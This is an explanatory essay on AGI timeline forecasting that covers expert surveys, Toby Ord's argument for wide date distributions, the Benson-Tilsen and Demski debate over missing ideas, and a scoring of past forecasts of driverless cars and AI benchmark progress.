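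Wording led to a reporting error with this panel too. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, so the answer doesn't measure that probability. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute restored the original wording after criticism, in which titotal seems to have played an important part.

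People who follow AI forecasting closely give much earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median among those who took the group's previous survey was 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. They chose to answer a survey from a group known for early dates, so they are not a random sample, but they may also have thought about the question more than most researchers.

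A lower threshold gives even earlier answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The poll is small, but its respondents disagreed about whether AGI already existed even with a shared definition.

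### Ord's case for a wide distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that informed people have disagreed for so long that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who has seen much the same evidence, puts the median for automating all remote work at 2045.

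Suppose one forecaster is sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another, equally well informed, is sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2060. If neither has a better record, each is about equally likely to be the more accurate. Each should therefore give the other's range about half the probability, so both forecasts should run from 2028 to 2060. Ord adds that experts' own forecasts are already broad. Even Kokotajlo, known for early dates, gives an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050.

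Ord defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He therefore places half of his probability within about 12 years and spreads the other half over more than a century. He compares anyone who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as though it won't.

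Some readers replied that Ord's threshold combines events that could come years apart. He also mentions the point at which half of people are permanently unemployable, which AI might cause well before or well after it could take over the world. His range could therefore be wide partly because the event is unclear. Ord granted that the threshold was vague, but answered that he wants to know by when people must have finished preparing. With a precise milestone, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to forecast how that milestone relates to the danger. It would also turn attention to the last 1% of jobs, which hardly matter for his purpose. This is a fair reason to accept a vague threshold in planning, though the vagueness makes his 2038 estimate hard to compare with the surveys or to score later.

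Another reply came from a forecaster who gave even odds of AI fully automating AI research within five years. Accounting for other experts' views widened the forecast a little and moved the median somewhat later. Someone who has studied the arguments closely may have grounds to doubt that everyone who disagrees is equally well informed. The forecaster usually publishes numbers close to the unadjusted view, so that people don't defer to estimates that are themselves based on deference. Ord's method needs such independent numbers. If every expert first blended in everyone else's opinion, the published forecasts would converge even if no one had learned anything about AI.

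Each expert's own uncertainty made up 49% of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers about AI in general. If an expert with typical uncertainty followed the advice and adopted the whole panel's spread, the standard deviation of their forecast would be roughly 1.4 times as large (the square root of 1/0.49). The figure for AGI dates could differ.

Some of the spread between experts comes from how people answer surveys. If two researchers would have swapped dates had they received each other's version of the question, a forecaster can learn little about AI from their disagreement. That is a reason to distrust both dates, as Ord recommends, but it also makes the gap between them a poor guide to how wide the forecast should be. Ord's median of 2038 and upper end of 100 years are his own judgements, because his argument doesn't imply those particular figures.

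The spread of opinion can also be too narrow. Experts read the same papers and work on similar systems, so they could all miss the same obstacle or shortcut. Their combined forecast would then give the correct date little or no weight, however many experts took part.

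## The dispute over whether key ideas are still missing

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated whether AGI faces an obstacle that a whole field could miss. Benson-Tilsen thought AGI probably needs several ideas about how minds work that nobody has had yet. Demski thought AI companies might be close to having what they need. He began by giving a 50% to 60% chance that AI would do almost anything better than people by about 2030, while Benson-Tilsen gave 0.5% to 1%. Both are AI safety researchers who think AGI is dangerous and want work on it to stop.

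### What success on many tasks shows

Benson-Tilsen sets out his argument in five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge, so AGI is probably a long way off unless there is evidence to the contrary.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
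4. Forecasters should therefore be quite uncertain, leaning somewhat towards earlier dates.
5. Being uncertain means spreading the probability over many decades.

Demski accepts the first step but expects the ideas to be easier to find. He rejects the second step's conclusion because the same reasoning would have implied that bridges were a long way off even while engineers were building the first one. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a bridge is much more likely once builders are at work, but replies that anyone who predicts it will be finished within a few years must also know roughly what building the first bridge requires.

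Their dispute is mostly about the third step. Language models do many things that once seemed to need general intelligence, and Demski counts this as evidence that the main ideas have already been found. Benson-Tilsen replies that people who draw this conclusion miss half of the lesson, which he calls the "missing update". When an AI writes a good essay, the AI may be more intelligent than people expected, or essays may need less intelligence than people thought.

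As an invented example, suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that current methods contain all the key ideas. The forecaster thinks success on many tasks is 90% likely if they do, but only 5% likely if some ideas are missing. Seeing that success raises the 10% to 67%. If the forecaster then realises that a system without all the key ideas could also have done these tasks, and changes the 5% to 50%, the estimate drops from 67% to 17%.

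The evidence for that change is that AI often fails at things any person with the same skills could do. Demski could discuss textbook category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, with a language model at length and find no mistakes, but the model made basic errors as soon as he asked something slightly new. He agrees with part of the missing update, because he had expected a model that could converse this well to understand more. He is less sure that further progress needs a deep new idea, because so much past progress came from making models bigger and improving them step by step.

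Demski's first, simpler argument was that OpenAI's GPT-1 wrote at roughly primary-school level in 2018 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at graduate level in 2024, so it would be odd if progress stopped right at human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the models learned from human writing, which is a good reason to expect them to stall there, and Demski withdrew the argument in that form. His better evidence was that companies had changed their training method twice. In 2022 they began to train models on people's ratings of their answers, and in 2024 on tasks where a program can check the answer. The second method lets a model improve beyond what people can write, as long as people can still test its answers.

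Benson-Tilsen also doubts that models can learn from human writing how to make discoveries. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts, so the text contains few examples of the thinking that led to the proofs. Training on tasks that a program can grade partly fills this gap, because the model produces its own long attempts and learns from those that work. But nobody has a program that can assess whether a new concept is worth having.

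They also disagreed about two experiments. In one, researchers trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write the function's code. Demski took this as a small sign of creativity. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a label to a concept it already had, whereas a child forms the idea of a chair first and learns the word later. The other experiment was the BabyLM challenge, in which entrants train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Demski thought this suggested that models need so much data because companies have had little reason to reduce the amount. Benson-Tilsen observed that GPT-2 is far worse than current models, and Demski answered that the entrants had small budgets.

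Mateusz Bagiński, who took part in an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. He said Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, but should then expect further shortcomings that nobody had named. Demski replied that AI companies can try again after every failure, so they don't need to foresee all the problems. That is a good reason to think they will succeed eventually, but each retry takes time, and the argument was about 2030.

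By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. Companies had found a major new training method roughly once every two years, and he expected them to run out of money for ever larger training runs between 2028 and 2030, so one or two more such changes would have to be enough. He had admitted at the start that his median moved between decades and single-digit years, depending on whether he had last talked to Benson-Tilsen or Kokotajlo.

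### What would change their minds, and the results of 2026

Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: independently invent many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human mathematicians, independently do insightful science, and match 2025 models after training on 300 times less data. He later thought the factor of 300 should have been 1,000 or 3,000. His timeline would shorten the most if models invented interesting new concepts.

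Demski would estimate later dates for transformative AI if models still played unfamiliar games worse than a child at the end of 2025. He excluded Pokémon because developers had already adapted their systems to it. He would also count it against the current approach as a whole if nothing extraordinary had happened by about 2030.

The clearest evidence since then comes from mathematics. In 2025 Demski found that a model's proof of a new theorem usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot. In February 2026 Scientific American still described AI as "nowhere near" solving major open problems. Three months later OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary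 Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

By August OpenAI had ten more results, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It said each had cost under $2,000, and it published material in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. In May, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* had argued that outsiders can't separate a gain in intelligence from the effect of a rich company turning its resources on something few people were working on. The low cost partly addresses that concern for the ten problems. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success, and without that number nobody can calculate a success rate.

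These results favour Demski on whether models could soon do original mathematics. They don't yet contradict Benson-Tilsen's first prediction, which was about concepts rather than proofs. The closest case to a contradiction is Erdős problem 1196, which Liam Price solved with ChatGPT despite having no formal training in mathematics. Nature reports that the solution's strategy surprised specialists. A surprising strategy is more than a correct proof, but it still falls short of a concept that other mathematicians build on.

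The mathematician Daniel Litt made the same distinction. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he expects to lose a bet about AI in mathematics on which he had given 3 to 1 odds, and he says he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He then asks whether a language model could invent something like the scheme, a concept that reshaped algebraic geometry. Willison (2026) quotes a September warning from another mathematician, Terence Tao, that AI is using up the supply of good open problems. Tao's worry makes sense only if AI still solves good problems much faster than anyone, including AI, can pose them.

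In November 2026, METR's researchers judged that none of the evaluations AI models had designed for them was useful. This fits the second prediction, though it covers only one kind of research and one set of judges. The mathematical results don't test the third prediction, about data.

Demski worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. Benson-Tilsen's predictions reduce that risk because he wrote them down beforehand, though what counts as "interesting" is still open to argument. Other forecasters have also set tests in advance. *hurtling through 2026* describes two: solving the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI did, and writing an original text adventure with ten hours of high-quality play, which AI hadn't managed.

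A commenter under the exchange thought the main weakness of language models was acting over long periods, so he proposed a different test. He would accept short timelines with at least 75% confidence if AI could do realistic software tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours. Results on METR's self-contained tasks suggest that AI has passed that level, while the figures from OpenAI's own work in October 2026 imply that it can do tasks that take people about two hours. Whether AI has passed his test therefore depends on which tasks count as realistic. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, in *what the hell happened with agi timelines in 2026*, ranks this gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

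Forecasts of very fast progress can be compatible with the view that a key idea is still missing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only on software tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking. A forecaster could accept that prediction and still agree with Benson-Tilsen about AGI.

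### Predicting an idea nobody has had

Benson-Tilsen can't say what the missing ideas are, and Demski sometimes complains that he is postulating something big and hard without saying where it comes from. Philosophers have explained why nobody could fully answer that complaint. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), imagines someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the person describes its rim, spokes and hub, and so invents it.

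The argument rules out describing a future idea in detail, but not estimating the probability that someone will have it. A teacher who has seen how long similar puzzles took can be 90% sure that one of thirty pupils will solve a puzzle by Friday, even without knowing the solution. Davidson did much the same for AGI when he compared it with other ambitious technologies. The forecaster only needs to describe the idea by what it will let AI do, and then find out how long comparable advances took.

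But forecasters can learn little from that outside description about which waits are comparable. Companies may need two years to find the missing idea if it resembles training on checkable tasks, or generations if it resembles the theory of probability. Popper and MacIntyre therefore give forecasters a reason to widen the range of dates, but not to prefer late dates to early ones.

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) bears on the chance that something is missing in the first place. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, although the evidence available at the time supported those theories about as well. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, he never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from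 the same inherited material. If able scientists often overlook whole theories, AI researchers' failure to think of a missing idea is only limited evidence that none is missing.

But Stanford's cases are about explaining nature, and engineers can often build things they can't explain. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an earlier essay by Benson-Tilsen, relays Kokotajlo's example of people breeding better animals for centuries without knowing how heredity works. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders started with animals that evolution had already refined, and that AI researchers have no such stock. Human writing may be a partial substitute, which brings the argument back to whether it contains enough of how people think.

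### What researchers list as missing

Many researchers have named abilities that AI still lacks. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, listed some on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave his own list to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. Litt listed the abilities AI lacks for research in mathematics in a post that Willison (2025) copied to his blog.

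Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has given several versions of his view on AGI. In January, he thought it probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). In February, he expected it in five to eight years (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (Sina, 2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports the June version.

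| Researcher | Abilities or resources listed as missing | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | March 2024: understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, planning | September 2026: still rejects language models as a route to human-level AI |
| Litt | July 2025: long context, long-term planning, consistency, clear rewards, training data | February 2026: had underrated existing models; doubts now centre on inventing concepts |
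| Karpathy | October 2025: more intelligence, better handling of images and other media, computer use, continual learning | February 2026: coding agents had begun to work in December |
| Hassabis | January 2026: continual learning, better memory, more efficient context, long-term reasoning and planning | February 2026: also consistency and asking the right question. June 2026: asking questions, memory, consolidation, not forgetting |

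Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports LeCun's latest statement of that view. Hassabis disagrees. He is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, and unsure only whether they will be enough on their own.

Karpathy and Hassabis both list continual learning as a gap. Hassabis's June list also includes not forgetting, which is part of the same problem. Developers freeze a model when its training ends, so it can use what a user tells it during a task but doesn't learn from it permanently. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, also considers this a central gap. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, yet he calls their loss of old knowledge when they learn something new "totally curable". People who agree that a problem exists can therefore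 disagree widely about how much work it will take to solve.

Other items have shrunk or changed. In 2025 Litt wanted models to have a longer context, which is the amount of text they can take in at once. By January 2026 Hassabis wanted models to store only what matters, and by June he said that long context wouldn't solve the problem of long-term intelligence. He also grants that worries about data running out had some truth, but says developers have since got more out of their existing data and methods. Karpathy's complaint that agents didn't work largely stopped applying to coding within months.

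The emphasis on reliability has varied. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, poor reliability would be the most likely reason. When he returned to the podcast in November 2025, he stressed instead that models generalise far worse than people. In February 2026 Hassabis still listed consistency as missing, because systems that win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad can fail at elementary problems when the wording changes. His June list leaves it out, but the list was short and given in an interview, so he may still think consistency is missing.

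Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons not to judge how close AGI is by counting the items left on such lists. The first is that a system could have every listed ability and still not be AGI, just as a bridge doesn't stand merely because nobody can name what would make it fall. The second is that a weak version of an idea can make the idea look solved. For example, AI programs have learned board games by playing against copies of themselves, but evolution and children's play involve a far richer kind of self-play. If a company announces next year that it has achieved continual learning, forecasters will have to decide whether it has built the version that matters for AGI.

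### Estimating what nobody listed

Comparing two lists can give a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. In the early 1990s, software engineers adapted the method to inspections in which two people separately read the same program and list its faults.

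Suppose one researcher lists 12 problems that stand between current AI and AGI, another lists 10, and 6 problems are on both lists. The second researcher has found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If the second is equally good at finding the rest, those 10 problems are half of the total, so there are 20:

total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The lists contain 16 different problems between them, which leaves 4 that neither researcher has named. If all problems take equally long to solve, those 4 would be 20% of the work, the same share that FutureSearch allowed for unknown problems in the AI 2027 forecast.

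The method assumes that a problem the first researcher missed is no harder for the second to notice. Shared blind spots, which can also mislead a survey, break that assumption. Suppose there are 40 problems, 20 that both researchers can notice and 20 that neither could. The first notices 12 of the visible ones, the second notices 10, and they share 6. The formula still gives 20, although 24 problems are unlisted and not 4. More generally:

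estimated total = true total / (1 + c)

The term c is zero if the researchers notice problems independently, and rises the more they tend to notice the same ones. In this example c is 1, which halves the estimate. Copying also lowers the estimate, because someone who adds continual learning to a list after hearing Hassabis mention it increases the overlap without checking anything.

When the calculation is applied to real lists, the result also depends heavily on how people count. Hassabis's January and February lists together contain six items: continual learning, memory, context, planning, consistency and asking the right question. Litt's list has five, and the two share context, planning and consistency. The formula gives a total of 6 × 5 / 3 = 10 problems. Hassabis and Litt named eight between them, which leaves two unnamed. If memory and context count as one item, the total drops to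 about 8.3, which leaves about 1.3 unnamed. Litt was also writing only about mathematics and ended his list with "etc.", so he left out things he could have named. Such omissions make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

A better test would be to ask a dozen researchers from different fields to independently list every remaining problem and estimate how long each might take. Neuroscientists and roboticists might notice problems that people who train language models miss. The result would still be closer to a minimum than a full count, since the lists would omit any problem that none of the researchers could notice. The time estimates could also fall far short, because a single unlisted problem could take longer than everything on the lists.

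### What a missing idea does to a forecast

Suppose the known work will take 42 months, about the sum of Lifland's medians for the AI 2027 gaps. There is also a chance p that AGI needs one more idea, which researchers start looking for only once the known work is done. The wait for it averages 15 years, or 180 months, and the idea is equally likely to arrive in any month of the search. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived t months after the known work ends is then:

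p × e^(−t/180)

This falls to 50% at the median and to 10% at the 90th percentile. If p is 20%, the chance of any delay is below 50%, so the median stays at 42 months. The 90th percentile comes when e^(−t/180) equals one half, which is 125 months later, at 167 months.

| Chance that an idea is missing | Median | 90th percentile | 90th percentile if the wait averages 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 months | 42 months | 42 months |
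| 20% | 42 months | 167 months | 84 months |
| 40% | 42 months | 292 months | 125 months |
| 60% | 75 months | 365 months | 150 months |
| 80% | 127 months | 416 months | 167 months |

Two forecasters who put the chance of a missing idea at 10% and 40% would publish the same median date for AGI, three and a half years away. But the first would be 90% sure of AGI by then, while the second would reach 90% only at a date more than 24 years away. Raising the chance of a missing idea from 40% to 60% makes the median almost three years later. A forecaster who gives only a median can therefore hide a large doubt about missing ideas, and a small change in that doubt can later look like a sudden change of mind.

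The delays are shorter if researchers look for the idea while they do the known work. With a 60% chance that the idea is missing, the median returns to 42 months and the 90th percentile falls from 365 months to 323. But researchers can search early only if they already know that something is missing.

The chance of a missing idea should also rise as time passes without AGI. In this simple model, it jumps to 100% just after month 42, because nothing else could explain the delay. Benson-Tilsen objected to a similar drop in Demski's forecast after 2030, and asked why he didn't spread his probability more smoothly over small and large amounts of remaining work. Uncertainty about how long the known work will take makes the change more gradual. If that work is equally likely to take 24, 42 or 84 months, a forecaster who started with a 20% chance of a missing idea should raise it to about 42% after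 four years without AGI.

In an earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen suggested a more general version, a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which describes the total wait for a certain number of ideas that have to arrive one after another. He gave a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a median of about 2075, but called these figures "butt-numbers" because he had almost no idea how much understanding was missing.

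The same approach shows where he and Demski differ, although neither calculated his forecast this way. Suppose the known work again takes 42 months, and both are certain that at least one idea is missing. Within five years, that leaves 18 months to find whatever else AGI needs.

| Average wait for each idea | Chance of AGI within five years, one idea missing | Chance of AGI within five years, two ideas missing |
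|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 53% | 17% |
| 15 years | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Demski thought one or two new training methods were still needed and expected about one every two years. His final estimate of 30% lies between the two figures in the top row. Benson-Tilsen's 0.5% to 1% is close to the figure for two ideas that take 15 years each. The two could therefore agree on how many ideas are missing and still give chances that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

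Demski bases his estimate of a two-year wait on two changes in training method, and he also expects AI to speed up the search. Benson-Tilsen bases his longer estimate on the history of ideas, in which he thinks most researchers never have the kind of insight required. Demski asked which fields he was comparing AI with, since programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster just by working on it, and rocket engineers may improve an engine several times in a career. Benson-Tilsen didn't name a set of past ideas whose waits anyone could measure.

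## Past forecasts of driverless cars and AI progress, scored

Nobody can yet score Demski's or Benson-Tilsen's forecast of AGI, but the dates of many forecasts of nearer events have passed, enough to show how those forecasts erred. Developers of driverless cars expected to finish years earlier than they did. People who predicted how well AI would do on tests, especially in mathematics, mostly expected slower progress than actually occurred.

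### Driverless cars

Three companies working on driverless cars gave these dates in the 2010s.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A ride-hailing service by 2021, using cars with no steering wheel | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company building the system, in 2022 |
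| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla offered no driverless rides that year |

Brin was about three years out if a service near one city counts. The other two forecasts failed outright.

Early work on driverless cars had gone well. In 2007, several cars drove themselves through mock city traffic on a closed course in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. By 2023, according to Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise had driven millions of miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Many other companies had given up by then.

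According to the essay, engineers can discover some problems only after solving earlier ones. A car must stay in its lane before it can encounter windblown rubbish, and it must cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to encounter a fire crew. Most people in the field expected rain, roadworks and faded lane markings, but other problems were harder to foresee. Pedestrians put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to confuse them, cars drove into fire scenes, and a Cruise car stopped in wet concrete.

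A made-up example shows why testing finds so few of these problems. Suppose there are 900 kinds of awkward situation. A car meets each of 300 common ones once every 100,000 miles on average, each of 300 rare ones once every million miles, and each of 300 very rare ones once every ten million. If a situation comes up once every M miles, the chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is:

1 − e^(−m/M)

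After a million miles, a company has encountered nearly all the common situations, about 190 of the rare ones and about 29 of the very rare ones. About 380 situations remain unseen, and about 110 are still unseen after ten million miles.

Each new city also has its own streets, weather and local rules. Waymo could learn little about winter driving in Phoenix, where it rarely snows. The problem of cost also became clear only once the cars were in service. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 support workers for each car, and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. A taxi company that needs that many staff may save little by removing the driver. California had suspended Cruise's permits a month earlier, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

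Waymo kept expanding, and by the end of 2025 it was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In 2026 driverless taxis are an ordinary service in parts of some cities but unavailable in most places. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* points out that they still need some human intervention.

*The AI Progress Paradox* concluded from cases like this one that dates extrapolated from AI's current abilities are "always likely to be optimistic". Its author expected AGI to take decades. Since then, forecasts of AI's test results have mostly been too pessimistic.

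### Test scores and mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, arranged a paid forecasting contest on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best AI at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had expected.

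In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a larger contest with 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of those questions. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
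|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so they evidently weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

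The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel of experts also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. After new models came out, the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

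The best counterexample is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers a single year and scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected AGI early. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers a program can check, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost as close on RE-Bench, with a forecast of 1.1 and a result of 1.13. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88% against a result of 80.9%), and too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%). Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecast was too low partly because respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest a danger.

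Some of these forecasters answered after OpenAI announced, while the survey was open, that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the answers by date. The median forecast from before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before its deadline.

The 421 forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given the forecasters an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised a typical forecast only to about $19 billion.

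Forecasters have also overestimated some measures of AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Predicting the effort put into AI is therefore a different problem from predicting AI's capabilities.

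### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself with 18 months of results. Most of the numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

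| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
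| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He blames his own misses partly on hedging. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings.

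Mathematics surprised people most. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters put the chance for that year at only 5%. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm it, so for now these forecasts only appear to have failed. Gary Marcus had dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 prediction of this kind of progress by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

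Todd's comparison has several weaknesses. He was scoring himself, and he didn't apply one scoring rule to all the groups on the same set of questions. Of the five formal forecasts he counted, three were inside his ranges and two were far too slow, but some of the five aren't due until the end of 2026. In October 2026, a forecast of December's best score can already have proved too low, but it can't yet have proved too high. This doesn't change the verdict on the FrontierMath forecasts, which AI beat by years, but it makes the general pattern look more one-sided than it may be by the new year.

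His verdict on company leaders is also generous. He writes that anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done well. The upper end is three times as long as promised, and a five-year forecast off by the same factor would come true ten years late. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, and it counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, though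 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

### Dates that stay the same distance away

Forecasters can also do well by luck. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander checked the answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found that the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had correctly predicted 2023 as the year AI would write a good high-school history essay.

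The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and its forecasts did far worse, with nine milestones arriving before the median date and none after it. Part of this is the same timing problem, since none of the 2022 medians was earlier than 2024 and so no milestone could yet be late in 2023. But eight of the nine arrived before the year by which researchers had given them even a 10% chance. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take 4 to 10 years. The researchers also expected AI to succeed at professional poker in 2027, though an AI had already beaten champions in 2019.

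Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, such as six for something hard but not impossible, and would pick the same number whenever they were asked. If the event then happens in 2023, people who answered in 2016 look wiser than those who answered in 2022, even though both gave the same number. The median milestone date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about half the shift expected if people had given the same number of years each time.

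The writer Charles Platt had noticed the same pattern in forecasts of human-level AI, which he said always put it about 30 years away. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference had been much bolder, telling their funder that ten men could make "a significant advance" in two months in areas such as language and creativity.

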